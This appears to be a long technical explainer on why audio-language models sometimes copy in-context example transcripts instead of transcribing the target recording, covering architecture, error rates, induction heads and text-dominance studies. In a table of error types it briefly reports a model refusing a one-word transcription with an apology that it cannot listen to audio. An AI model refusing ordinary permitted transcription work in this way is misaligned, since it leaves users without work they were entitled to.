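# Audio-language models that copy their prompt examples instead of transcribing speech in low-resource languages

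## How an audio-language model transcribes speech from examples

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as well as text as input and answers in text. Before asking it to transcribe a recording, called the target audio, a user can put a few in-context examples in the prompt to show the model what the task and the language look like. These examples are transcripts of other recordings, usually paired with the recordings themselves. This method is most appealing for low-resource languages, which have little transcribed speech for training. In these languages, the model can also fail by example copying, which means it writes out the transcript of one of the examples even though the speaker in the target audio said something else.

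### From waveform to text

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides these models into three parts: a speech encoder, an adapter (also called a projector), and a large language model, which acts as the decoder.

A recording starts as a waveform, a list of numbers that give the sound pressure at each instant. Qwen3.5-Omni, a recent model, resamples it to 16,000 numbers per second, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). It then computes a mel-spectrogram, which gives the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands. Each column of the spectrogram covers 25 milliseconds, and a new column begins every 10 milliseconds, so ten seconds of speech become about 1,000 columns. The speech encoder, a neural network that the team trained on 40 million hours of audio with machine-made transcripts, then shortens the sequence sixteenfold.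 It outputs one vector (a list of numbers) for every 160 milliseconds, or about 62 vectors for the ten seconds.

The language model cannot use these vectors as they stand. Developers usually design and train speech encoders and language models separately, so the two rarely represent things in compatible ways, as Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026) point out in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*. The adapter converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. In Phi-4-Multimodal, which Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes, the adapter is a small two-layer network that turns each speech vector of 1,024 numbers into one of 3,072 numbers, the size that the language model uses for text. Many adapters also shorten the sequence, because encoded speech is usually much longer than its transcript and takes a lot of computation for a language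 model to process, as *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026) explains.

The decoder receives the adapted speech vectors and the vectors for the prompt's text in one sequence. Some designs keep the audio outside this sequence, and the decoder accesses it separately. The decoder writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list, which in Qwen3.5-Omni has 250,000 entries. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every entry on the list. The software picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the sequence and runs the decoder again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

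According to Moumen and colleagues, the decoder often holds more than 90% of an audio-language model's parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Microsoft first trained its decoder, a language model, on 5 trillion tokens of text, then froze it and trained the encoder and adapter on about 2 million hours of transcribed speech in eight languages. After that stage, the combined model could only transcribe. A second round, on about 100 million samples, added tasks such as translation, summarising and answering questions. The written request in the prompt determines whether the finished model transcribes or does one of these other tasks.

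### Recognisers trained only for transcription

A conventional speech recogniser also begins with an encoder, but its second half is narrower. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes two main designs. In the first, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network assigns a letter or a blank to each slice of sound. Software then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks, so that "d d i n n _ n e r r" becomes "dinner". Given the sound, CTC treats the letter in each slice as independent of the letters in the others. It therefore learns very little about which words tend to follow which, so developers often add a separate language model to supply that knowledge.

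The second design, the encoder-decoder recogniser, is closer to an audio-language model. The best-known example is OpenAI's Whisper. Its decoder predicts each token partly from the tokens it has already written, so it does learn which words go together. Whisper also accepts some preceding text, and researchers have used it with in-context examples. However, *TICL* (Zheng, Yegorova and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) notes that Whisper's relatively small context window limits how many examples fit.

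So the two families differ partly in degree. A plain CTC recogniser can garble a sentence, but it cannot copy an example transcript because it has no input for one. An audio-language model accepts any text the user supplies, and its decoder can use all of it when generating the transcript.

### The few-shot prompt

Zero-shot prompting means asking for a transcript with no in-context examples, and few-shot prompting means supplying a handful. In the usual few-shot layout the pairs come first and the target audio follows. Li and Niehues (2026), in *Multimodal In-context Learning for ASR of Low-resource Languages*, print the prompt that they used with Phi-4-Multimodal (ASR is automatic speech recognition). It has this order:

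| Part of the prompt | Form in which it reaches the decoder |
|---|---|
| Instruction to learn the language from the samples and transcribe | Exact text |
| Recording 1 | Encoded sound |
| Transcript 1 | Exact text |
| Further recordings, each followed by its transcript | Encoded sound, then exact text |
| Target audio | Encoded sound |
| Request to transcribe the clip and output only the transcription | Exact text |

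A common variant includes the transcripts of the examples but not their recordings. In both versions, the decoder has to produce the transcript of the target audio.

Phi-4-Multimodal uses one position in the sequence for every 80 milliseconds of sound, so the audio in a prompt with ten recorded examples and a target, each ten seconds long, fills 1,375 positions. Microsoft trained the model on recordings of up to half an hour for summarising, but on at most 30 seconds of audio, or 375 positions, for every other task. The prompt therefore contains more than three times as much audio as the model was trained to handle for transcription.

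The task has a compact mathematical form. Let a be the target audio, C the set of examples, and t a possible transcript made up of the tokens w₁ to wₙ. The model gives t the probability

p(t | a, C) = p(w₁ | a, C) × p(w₂ | w₁, a, C) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, a, C)

The bar means "given". The first factor is the probability of the first token given the audio and the examples. The second is the probability of the second token given the audio, the examples and the first token, and so on to the end. If a three-token transcript has factors of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.36. The decoder therefore conditions each new token on the tokens it has already written.

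The audio a and the examples C play the same role in this formula, so the words of the transcript t can come from either one. How much the model relies on each depends on what it learned in training.

### Exact text and encoded sound

The examples and the target audio reach the model in different forms. A tokeniser cuts a transcript into tokens, and the model looks up one stored vector for each. The same token always gets the same vector at this stage, and the original string can be recovered exactly. This holds even for a language the model was not trained on, because a tokeniser that works down to single bytes, as Qwen3.5-Omni's does, can encode any string, though it may need more and shorter tokens. The decoder also produces its output from the same set of tokens.

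The target audio has no such fixed code. The same sentence produces a different waveform and different vectors each time it is read aloud, even by the same person. Each vector covers a fixed slice of time, which may hold part of a syllable or a pause, rather than a particular word or letter. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) describes the encoder's output as low-level phonetic and acoustic information, which the adapter has to make more like text. The result only approximates text, and the decoder must infer from it which tokens match the speaker's words. Audio also takes up more of the prompt than text does. In a sample of prompts for Phi-4-Multimodal, Li and Niehues counted about three times as many positions for the example recordings as for their transcripts.

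Acoustic grounding is the degree to which the output depends on what the speaker says in the target audio. One can test it by keeping the examples C fixed and replacing the target audio with a recording of a different sentence. The more the probabilities of the possible transcripts change, the stronger the grounding. If they hardly change, the model is producing its transcript from the prompt text and what it learned in training.

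*All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026), a study of tests in which models answer questions about sound, distinguishes how well a model can score without any audio from how much of the audio it uses. The score without audio matters in these tests because a question can give away its own answer. A transcription prompt rarely gives away the transcript, so a long, correct transcript is good evidence that the model used the audio, unless an example happens to contain the same sentence. An incorrect transcript is harder to interpret, because the model may have used the audio and decoded it badly, or hardly used it at all.

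### Word and character error rates

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER). It aligns the output with the correct transcript, counts the words that the model substituted, deleted or inserted, and divides by the length of the correct transcript:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the correct transcript

Suppose the speaker says "the boat left at dawn" and the model writes "the boats left dawn". The model substituted one word and deleted another, so the WER is 2/5, or 40%. The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. The model inserted an "s" and deleted three characters (the word "at" and a space), and the spoken sentence has 21 characters including spaces, so the CER is 4/21, or 19%.

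Both rates can pass 100%, because the number of insertions has no upper limit. Suppose the speaker says only "come in" and the model writes "the boat left at dawn". The output has two substitutions and three insertions, and the correct transcript has only two words, so the WER is 250%. The CER is at least 200%, since the output has 14 more characters than the correct transcript, which has seven. An empty output would score 100% on both, because every word and character would count as a deletion. A model that writes a fluent but unrelated sentence can therefore score worse than one that writes nothing.

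Word error rate (WER) is the default measure even for systems that cover many languages, but *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (2024) points out that it breaks down for languages such as Thai and Chinese, which don't separate words. WER also heavily penalises errors in languages that build long words out of many parts, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong. Character error rate (CER) counts only the wrong character. *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (2024) gives the example of a Tatar word that takes seven words to translate into English. Neither rate shows where the wrong words came from, so a badly misrecognised sentence and a copied example can have the same score.

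### Low-resource languages and the appeal of examples

A low-resource language has little transcribed speech, and often little text, available for training. The term refers to the amount of data, not the number of speakers. *Speech LLMs in Low-Resource Scenarios* (Fong, Matassoni and Brutti, 2025) includes languages whose recordings nobody has transcribed by hand, and notes that scarce data can affect every component of the system. The cutoff in hours varies between definitions. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) sets it at ten hours of transcribed speech.

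Most of the world's more than 7,000 languages have little or no support in speech recognition. Qwen3.5-Omni, which was trained on a very large dataset, covers 113 languages and dialects. Error rates differ widely even among languages with many speakers. Jurafsky and Martin report that good systems from around 2023 and 2024 had word error rates (WER) of roughly 1.4% on clear recordings of English audiobooks and 51.2% on a collection of Swahili read aloud.

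The usual way to add a language to a model is fine-tuning, or further training on transcribed speech in that language. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and requires data, computing power and expertise that many language communities lack. Few-shot prompting does not require these resources or change the weights. *FSA-GRPO* (2026) describes it as adaptation without gradient updates, which are the small corrections made to the weights during training. Someone with ten recordings and their transcripts can try it immediately on an existing model and change the examples between requests. The transcripts give the decoder examples of the language's script, spelling and some of its vocabulary.

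In audio-language models that encode each recording separately, the examples in the prompt do not change how the speech encoder represents the target audio. The encoder's weights stay fixed, and only the decoder processes the examples and the target audio together. If the encoder represents the sounds of a language poorly, good transcripts in the prompt will not improve that representation.

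## What the failure looks like

An output counts as example copying if it exactly or nearly reproduces the transcript of an in-context example but the speaker in the target audio said something else.

To detect example copying, researchers compare the output with every example transcript in the prompt, ignoring capitals and punctuation. If one matches, they check that it differs from the correct transcript. The copy rate is the share of test recordings flagged this way. This definition depends only on the text, so a model that copies may still have used the audio a little, for instance to choose which example to repeat.

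### Forms of copying

Suppose the speaker says "the boat left at dawn", and the prompt contains two examples with the transcripts "my sister sells fish every Friday" and "we planted maize behind our house". Copying could then produce any of these invented outputs:

| Output | Form | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| my sister sells fish every Friday | One example repeated whole | 120% |
| my sister sells fish every Friday we planted maize behind our house | Two examples joined | 240% |
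| my boat sells fish every Friday | One example with a word changed | 100% |

When the output joins two examples, neither one matches the whole output, so a check also has to look for each example inside it. When the output changes a word in an example, the new word may come from the audio, as "boat" could here. There is no natural point at which an altered copy stops being a copy, so anyone who reports a copy rate has to choose a cutoff and state it.

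A model can also return the same output for every recording. This shows only when outputs from several recordings are compared, for instance when fifty different clips all produce "my sister sells fish every Friday". It is example copying only if the text comes from the prompt, because some models instead return a stock phrase learned in training. Replacing the examples separates the two cases, since a copied output changes with the examples and a stock phrase usually doesn't.

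### First-hand reports

First-hand reports of copying in speech recognition are scarce. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2026) give the clearest one in *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition*. They tested six models on English with up to four examples per prompt. They tried the usual layout, in which each transcript comes straight after its recording, on Phi-4-Multimodal and on Qwen2.5-Omni, an older relative of Qwen3.5-Omni. Phi-4-Multimodal failed completely with this layout on AMI, a collection of spontaneous speech recorded in meetings. The researchers attribute its very poor word error rate to "severe copying from the demonstration transcripts". Qwen2.5-Omni did not have this problem.

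Meng and colleagues observed copying but describe it only briefly. They do not report how many recordings it affected, or whether the model repeated whole examples, joined them or altered them. They also leave low-resource speech to future work. Microsoft trained Phi-4-Multimodal to transcribe English, so copying can occur even in a language well covered by a model's training.

Phi-4-Multimodal used the same layout successfully on L2-Arctic, a collection of English sentences read aloud by non-native speakers. Four randomly chosen examples from the same speaker lowered its word error rate from 6.7% to 6.1%, and four examples with similar wording to the target lowered it to 5.3%. Copying therefore depended on the recordings as well as on the model. The comparison does not isolate a cause, because meetings differ from read sentences in vocabulary, speaking style and sound quality.

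*TICL* reports a failure that may have been copying. In preliminary experiments, the prompt gave all the recordings first, including the target audio, and then all the example transcripts. This led to "severe hallucinations". In speech recognition, a hallucination is output that has no basis in the recording, which could be either a copied example or an invented sentence. The paper does not describe the outputs, so it does not show which occurred.

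Meng and colleagues used a similar order, and it improved the transcripts of all six of their models. They joined the recordings into one and had the model continue from the example transcripts, as if it had already transcribed the first part. They also blocked the end-of-answer token at the first step, so the model had to write something for the target audio. These details may explain why the order worked for them, though neither study tested that.

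### Why word error rate cannot identify copying

In the example above, the correct transcript, "the boat left at dawn", has five words. The copied example, "my sister sells fish every Friday", has six words and shares none of them. The best alignment has five substitutions and one insertion, so the word error rate is 6/5, or 120%. If the model had instead invented the sentence "he never told us his name", which also has six words and shares none with the correct transcript, the word error rate would still be 120%. The word error rate compares the output only with the correct transcript, so it cannot show that the model copied a prompt example.

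Word error rates above 100% also occur when the prompt has no examples to copy. *TICL* reports that Phi-4-Multimodal, given no examples, had rates of 101% in Dutch, 118% in Polish, 123% in Russian and 133% in Turkish. The model does not officially support speech recognition in any of these languages. Adding one example with similar wording lowered the Russian rate to 21%. A rate above 100% is therefore not evidence of copying by itself, and neither are the poor transcripts that Li and Niehues obtained in languages their models had not been trained on.

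### Other failures with little basis in the audio

Several other failures produce text that the speaker did not say. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested seven speech recognition systems on WildASR, a collection of difficult recordings in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It includes noisy and distorted speech, children's speech, very short utterances and sentences cut off in the middle. The standard instruction named the language and asked for a transcript with nothing added, and it contained no examples. The researchers sorted the errors they saw in English into five types:

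| Type of failure | What the speaker said | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Non-transcription output | A sentence about Tibetan meditation | The label "[sigh]" several times in a row |
| Full hallucination | "who identified" | "I don't know if I can." |
| Auto-completion | "so Putin took the" | The same four words, then sixteen invented ones |
| Refusal | "Yeah" | An apology, with a statement that it cannot listen to audio |
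| Sound-alike substitution | "he was searching" | "they were shouting" |

These failures differ in how much the output depends on the audio. A sound-alike substitution depends on it heavily, since "shouting" sounds like "searching". In auto-completion, the model transcribes the opening words correctly and then continues with a plausible sentence. A refusal contains nothing from the recording and can have an extreme error rate. The refusal in the table has 16 words and the correct transcript has one, so the word error rate for that clip is 1,600%. A few such clips can raise the average for a test set.

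Refusals can depend on the wording of the request. *Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could detect altered facts in news articles read aloud by synthetic voices. With Kazakh audio, Qwen2.5-Omni refused 2% of requests when prompted to answer directly and 33% when prompted to reason step by step first. On finer-grained questions with the step-by-step prompt, every response from another model, Qwen2-Audio, was a request for a recording, although the input was meant to include one.

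In the same study, two models never varied their answer. When asked directly about the Kazakh recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "unaltered" every time it did not refuse. Its accuracy was still 83%, because 85% of the 344 recordings were in fact unaltered. On a balanced set, Qwen2-Audio also gave one answer throughout and scored exactly 50%. The task was classification and the prompts had no examples, so this failure is related to example copying but distinct from it. Aristombayeva and colleagues warn against treating these results as a measure of how well the models understand audio, because the recordings were long, some models may have received only part of them, and none of the models officially supports Kazakh.

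In a repetition loop, the model writes the same word or phrase repeatedly within one output, as with "[sigh]" in the table. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists "unsupported repetition" among the hallucinations of speech recognisers built on language models, along with unintended translation, carrying out an instruction instead of transcribing, and leaving out large parts of the speech. A loop can occur without any examples in the prompt, but if the repeated phrase comes from an example, the output is both a loop and a copy.

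The best available counts are for output in the wrong language. In *OmniTag-LLM*, Farhadipour, Verdini and colleagues (2026) gave ten models recordings from the European Parliament and asked for a word-for-word transcript, along with labels such as the speaker's emotion. Their first prompt did not specify the transcript's language. They flagged an output as English if it contained at least three common English function words, such as "the" and "of", and more of these than function words from the language spoken. They then checked the result against the language the model had reported.

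Nvidia's Nemotron-Omni-30B wrote English for 45% to 46% of the German and French clips. MiniCPM-o-2.6 did so for 41% of the Spanish clips, while Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio did so for at most 3% of clips. The word-counting method is approximate, so it is more reliable for overall rates than for single clips.

When Nemotron answered German speech in English, its word error rate was 98% to 100%. The outputs that did not look English still had a rate of about 64%, so answering in the wrong language was only part of the problem. Farhadipour and colleagues lowered Nemotron's overall rate for German from 82% to 58% by telling the models to transcribe in the language spoken and not to translate. Some of the English outputs were translations, which score as badly as invented sentences even though translating requires the audio.

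Example copying can be harder to notice than any of these failures. A language detector catches English output, counting repeats catches a loop, and anyone can recognise an apology. A copied example is a real sentence in the right language, with the right script and spelling. A user who does not know the language could easily accept it, especially if they see only one output at a time.

### When repeating an example is correct

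Sometimes the output matches an example because the speaker said the same thing. Greetings, prayers and the openings of news bulletins recur word for word, and many speech collections contain the same sentence read by several people. The matching text is then the correct transcription and does not count as example copying.

Meng and colleagues tested this case directly on L2-Arctic by giving each model the target recording and its correct transcript as the only example, then asking it to transcribe that same recording. Word error rates fell from 5.5–7.8% without examples to 0.1–2.2%. A model that always repeats its example would also do well on this test, so they ran a second one with a single random example from a different speaker. Error rates stayed within half a percentage point of those without examples. The two tests show that the models could reuse an example when it matched the audio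 and ignore it otherwise. Both tests used the layout with all recordings first, so they do not contradict the copying that Phi-4-Multimodal showed on meetings with the other layout.

Researchers measuring how well a model adapts to a speaker or accent usually need to keep the target transcript out of the prompt. *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation* (2025) includes a condition where the examples come from a different speaker of the same variety of English, and there it excludes every example whose transcript is identical to the target's. Meng and colleagues also excluded identical sentences, except in the test designed to include them.

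*TICL* selects the examples whose transcripts are most similar to a rough first transcript of the target and describes no such exclusion. On L2-Arctic, where several speakers read the same sentences, four examples lowered Phi-4-Multimodal's word error rate from 8.47% to 2.62%. Meng and colleagues measured a much smaller drop with four similar examples, from 6.7% to 5.3%. The two studies chose and scored their examples differently, but some of the gap may come from prompts that already contained the target sentence.

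Removing identical sentences still leaves near-duplicates. Suppose an example reads "the boat left at noon" and the speaker says "the boat left at dawn". A model that copies the example gets four of the five words right, for a word error rate of only 20%, so copying can produce a good score as well as a bad one. The four shared words could have come from either the example or the audio, so only the last word helps identify the source. If the model writes "noon", it has probably followed the example, and if it writes "dawn", it has probably used the audio.

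## Why copying an example can beat transcribing the audio

An audio-language model assigns some probability to every possible output, including the true transcript and the transcript of each example. The prompt text alone can make an example's transcript much more probable than the true one. If the target audio then adds little support for the true transcript, the example's transcript remains more probable and the model may output it.

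### The true transcript against the copy

Let t be the true transcript and c an example transcript that the model might copy. As before, a is the target audio and C is the set of examples. The probability of a whole sentence is tiny, so its natural logarithm is easier to work with. The logarithm is zero for text that is certain and more negative for less likely text.

The audio gain of a text x is the rise in its log probability when the model is given the target audio, compared with the same prompt without it:

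G(x) = log p(x | a, C) − log p(x | C)

A text's final score is therefore its score without the audio plus its audio gain. The copy scores higher than the true transcript whenever

log p(c | C) + G(c) > log p(t | C) + G(t)

Suppose that without the audio, the copy scores −5 and a true transcript of 20 tokens scores −40. Suppose also that the audio doesn't change the copy's score. These numbers and the gains in the table are invented.

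| Text | Score without audio | Audio gain | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| True transcript, gain of 1.9 per token | −40 | 38 | −2 |
| True transcript, gain of 1 per token | −40 | 20 | −20 |

The true transcript beats the copy only if its audio gain exceeds 35, or 1.75 per token. The audio must therefore raise the probability of its typical token from about 14% to more than 78%. Because no probability can exceed 1, the gain can't exceed 40, so the true transcript needs more than seven-eighths of the largest possible gain. Even a gain of 1 per token, which makes the true transcript almost 500 million times more likely, is too small to beat the copy.

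If the speaker clearly says something other than the example, a model that decodes the speech well will lower the copy's probability, which makes G(c) negative. If G(c) were −20, the copy would fall to −25 and the true transcript would need a gain of only 15.

The inequality follows from the definition of audio gain, so no experiment can contradict it. Experiments can measure each term, given access to the model's probabilities, by scoring the same text with and without the recording. They can also show why the copy is more probable than the true transcript without the recording, and why the true transcript's audio gain is sometimes small, for instance because the encoder represents the language's sounds poorly.

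### Circuits that continue a repeated sequence

The decoder contains many attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the sequence to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a type called induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

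This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head stores at each position a record of the token before it. The later one, the induction head, finds a position whose record matches the current token and raises the probability of the token there. Suppose the prompt contains the example "my sister sells fish every Friday" and the output begins with "my". The induction head finds "sister", whose record is "my", and makes "sister" more likely. Once the decoder has written "sister", the same process makes "sells" more likely.

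The rule works whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the mechanism doesn't depend on knowing a language. They also proposed that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Disabling the heads in small models supported this, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

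Later experiments separated copying from learning a task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled attention heads in 12 text models with up to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate. When they left those heads intact, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

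Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead trained a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token it could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training text, which helps explain why ordinary training produces such a strong copying mechanism. A quarter of the way through training, the altered model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, against 93.7% for an ordinary model. At the end of training, it scored 19.5% on 34 few-shot tasks that call for new answers, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%, so a model can learn from examples without copying them well.

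An induction head still needs something to match before the output has any words. The prompt's formatting can provide it, because the same marker or request often comes before every example transcript and again before the output. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt for the text model LLaMA-7B, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. In a transcription prompt, a different first word usually follows the marker each time, so the marker's links to these words compete and each is weaker. The audio therefore has its best chance of preventing a copy at the first word.

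### Rare spellings

Without the audio, the decoder can predict the true transcript only from what it has learned about the language and the topic. In English, grammar and common phrases make many of the words fairly predictable. In a language that was rare in its training data, the same sentence consists of unfamiliar tokens, each of which lowers the transcript's score. The words of an example may be just as rare, but the prompt contains them in the right order, so an induction head can copy them.

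Repetition can make even meaningless text likely. Yan and colleagues gave text models sentences of random tokens, whose probability rose from near zero to close to one after ten repetitions. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) had reported a weaker effect in a model of 750 million parameters. Yan and colleagues suggest that the effect was stronger in their models because they were larger and trained on more data. A few-shot prompt usually contains each transcript only once, so it probably gives an example less of an advantage than ten repetitions would.

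Models may also be more likely to copy unfamiliar text word for word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) found two sets of copying heads in text models. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads copy whole words by their meaning. With the strongest token induction heads disabled, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased an English passage it would otherwise have repeated exactly. A sentence in a language the model barely knows is close to nonsense for it, so token induction heads would probably do most of the copying. Nobody appears to have tested this with speech.

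Rare spellings cannot explain why Phi-4-Multimodal copied its examples on the English meetings. Overlapping or indistinct speech may have kept the audio gain low there, but Meng and colleagues did not measure this.

The closest test of how copying competes with working out the answer uses only text. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models small invented languages whose words take one ending for size and another for number. One prompt defines "or" as the ending for big things and "nak" as the ending for many things, and gives the example "zud-or-um" for one big zud. The correct form for many big wugs is "wug-or-nak", but copying the number ending from the example gives "wug-or-um".

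The researchers compared the log probabilities of the two answers in 17 models. Six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size did not determine which answer a model favoured. Pythia-12B favoured the copy, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B favoured the correct form. The models ranked in the same order in a version of the test based on Southern Quechua.

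Yang and colleagues then continued training a small model with a penalty that stopped ten copy-favouring heads from attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Lowering the score of a copy does not enable the model to produce the right answer. By analogy, an audio-language model that cannot decode a recording would probably make some other error if its developers blocked copying.

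### How one copied word leads to the next

The inequality compares complete sentences, but the decoder generates one token at a time. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step and never revises it, so it can produce a copy even when the true transcript has the higher total score.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the speaker says "the boat left at dawn", the example in the prompt is "my sister sells fish every Friday", and each word is one token. The model assigns a probability of 0.40 to "the" as the first word and 0.90 to each later word of the true transcript. For the copy, it assigns 0.45 to "my" and 0.80 to each later word. The true transcript has a total probability of 0.26 and the copy only 0.15. Greedy decoding still produces the copy because it picks "my" as the more probable first word, and the most probable continuation from there is the rest of the example.

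Beam search keeps several partial transcripts and compares their totals, so it could find the true transcript in this case. It cannot help when the copy has the higher total, as in the last row of the table above.

Each copied word also extends the match between the output and the example. Xu and colleagues gave a text model the same sentence repeatedly and measured how its predictions changed. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of the sentence's tokens in more than 90% of cases. More repetitions raised it further until it levelled off, which the researchers call the self-reinforcement effect. The effect was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. A finished copy leaves the same sentence in both the prompt and the output, and this repetition may be how some copies turn into loops.

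The effect is strongest under greedy decoding because the software always picks the most probable token. *Penalty Decoding* (2023), a study of text generation, found a significant effect under greedy decoding and a smaller one when the software picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. A random pick sometimes departs from the repeated sentence and breaks the match, but in transcription it can also replace a correct word with a wrong one.

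Components other than induction heads may also help sustain this repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compares induction heads with individual neurons that activate when a model repeats itself. In the text models Pythia and LLaMA, the layers containing these heads and neurons did not overlap strongly.

### How much text models copy from long prompts

Newer text models still copy heavily from their prompts. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models arithmetic problems hidden in long passages of irrelevant numbers. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers counted how many of the three-token sequences in that reasoning also appeared in the prompt.

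With prompts of 8,000 tokens, this overlap ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. It rose with prompt length in every model, reaching 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus at 64,000 tokens. Chance can explain matches between short sequences, but it is very unlikely to explain why 52.7% of the ten-token sequences written by Qwen3.5-9B also appeared in the longest prompts.

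Models gave worse answers when they copied more from the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 55% to 64% of the problems when less than 40% of its ten-token sequences came from the prompt. Above that level, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero. In its correct answers, it had copied more from the passages needed to solve the problem and less from the filler. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models copied indiscriminately because they failed to focus on the relevant evidence.

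A training experiment supports this explanation. The researchers rewarded models for correct answers and for using text from the relevant passages, and penalised them for copying the rest. On a retrieval test, the overlap for one model fell from 36.9% to 27.0%. Across five tests, models trained this way scored up to 4.6 points higher on average than models rewarded only for correct answers. Without the penalty, rewarding the use of relevant passages lowered the average scores.

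These percentages come from reasoning about documents, which often requires quoting them, so they are not copy rates for speech recognition. A transcript should repeat an example only if the speaker said the same words. The results show that recent models still copy from their prompts, and that this copying is associated with poor use of the relevant evidence, which in transcription is the target audio.

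### What researchers have traced in models that process speech

No published study appears to have traced example copying in transcription to particular attention heads. The closest work is *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), which tested SpiritLM, a model that handles both speech and text, on the reverse task of reading English sentences aloud. A single example improved its performance. Disabling the 50 heads with the highest induction scores on speech removed this ability to learn from examples, while disabling 50 random heads did little damage. Half of the 50 high-scoring heads also ranked in the top 50 for text.

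SpiritLM converts speech into units from a fixed set, so the same unit can recur exactly and an induction head can match it. Many audio-language models instead give the decoder continuous vectors, which almost never repeat exactly. The SpiritLM result may therefore apply to the example transcripts in these models' prompts but not to the recordings.

*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) traced how text competes with audio in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. The researchers asked the models questions with two possible answers, one supported by an English recording and the other by a contradictory sentence in the prompt. When they disabled the components that mattered most for processing text, the share of answers that followed the audio rose across four types of question, from 33–44% to 67–85% in Qwen2-Audio and from 18–37% to 81–95% in Ultravox. The models had decoded the recordings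 but gave more weight to the text. In a low-resource language, the models may not decode the needed information at all, in which case disabling the text components would not recover it.

Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, found signs that the influence of text builds up as a model writes. They gave Qwen2-Audio false statements about a recording, for instance about the speaker's sex. When they stopped every new token from drawing on the false statement in the middle layers, the share of free-form answers that followed it fell from 100% to 38%. In multiple-choice questions, blocking only the direct link between the statement and the answer had no effect. They conclude that the statement influences the answer through the tokens in between. Copying one word after another could work similarly, although a false statement is not an example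 to imitate.

### What would count against this explanation

If this explanation is right, the model should usually score the copied example above the true transcript before it receives the audio. Researchers could check this on recordings where copying occurs. If the copied example usually scored lower without the audio, the prompt text would be an unlikely cause of the copying. The audio would then be raising the copy's score above the transcript's, perhaps because the target recording sounds like the example's.

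Disabling token induction heads should lower the copy rate more than disabling the same number of random heads. If it did not, some other mechanism would have to explain why the model copies the example instead of transcribing the audio. Researchers could also give the model the first few correct words of the transcript. If it still copied the example just as often, a wrong first word could not be the usual cause of the copying.

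## Experiments in which prompt text overrides the audio

Many audio-language models follow the text in their prompt when it contradicts the recording, a tendency researchers call text bias or text dominance. In most experiments on it, models answer questions about a recording, and few experiments measure the effect on a transcript. The experiments are relevant to example copying because they show that a model can decode a recording correctly and still answer from the text.

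### Descriptions that contradict a sound

*When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces MCR-BENCH, a test with 3,000 samples in three tasks. In audio question answering, the model answers yes-or-no questions about everyday sounds. In speech emotion recognition, it picks one of seven emotions for a line from the television series *Friends*. In vocal sound classification, it identifies sounds such as coughs and sighs.

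The researchers paired each recording with an accurate description, a contradictory one and an unrelated one. GPT-4o wrote the accurate and contradictory descriptions from the question and its correct answer. If the question is "Are people speaking?" and the answer is yes, the contradictory description is "There are no people speaking." The unrelated descriptions came from a collection of captions for other sounds. In the prompt, the researchers warned the model that the description might be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant, and told it to use the description with discretion.

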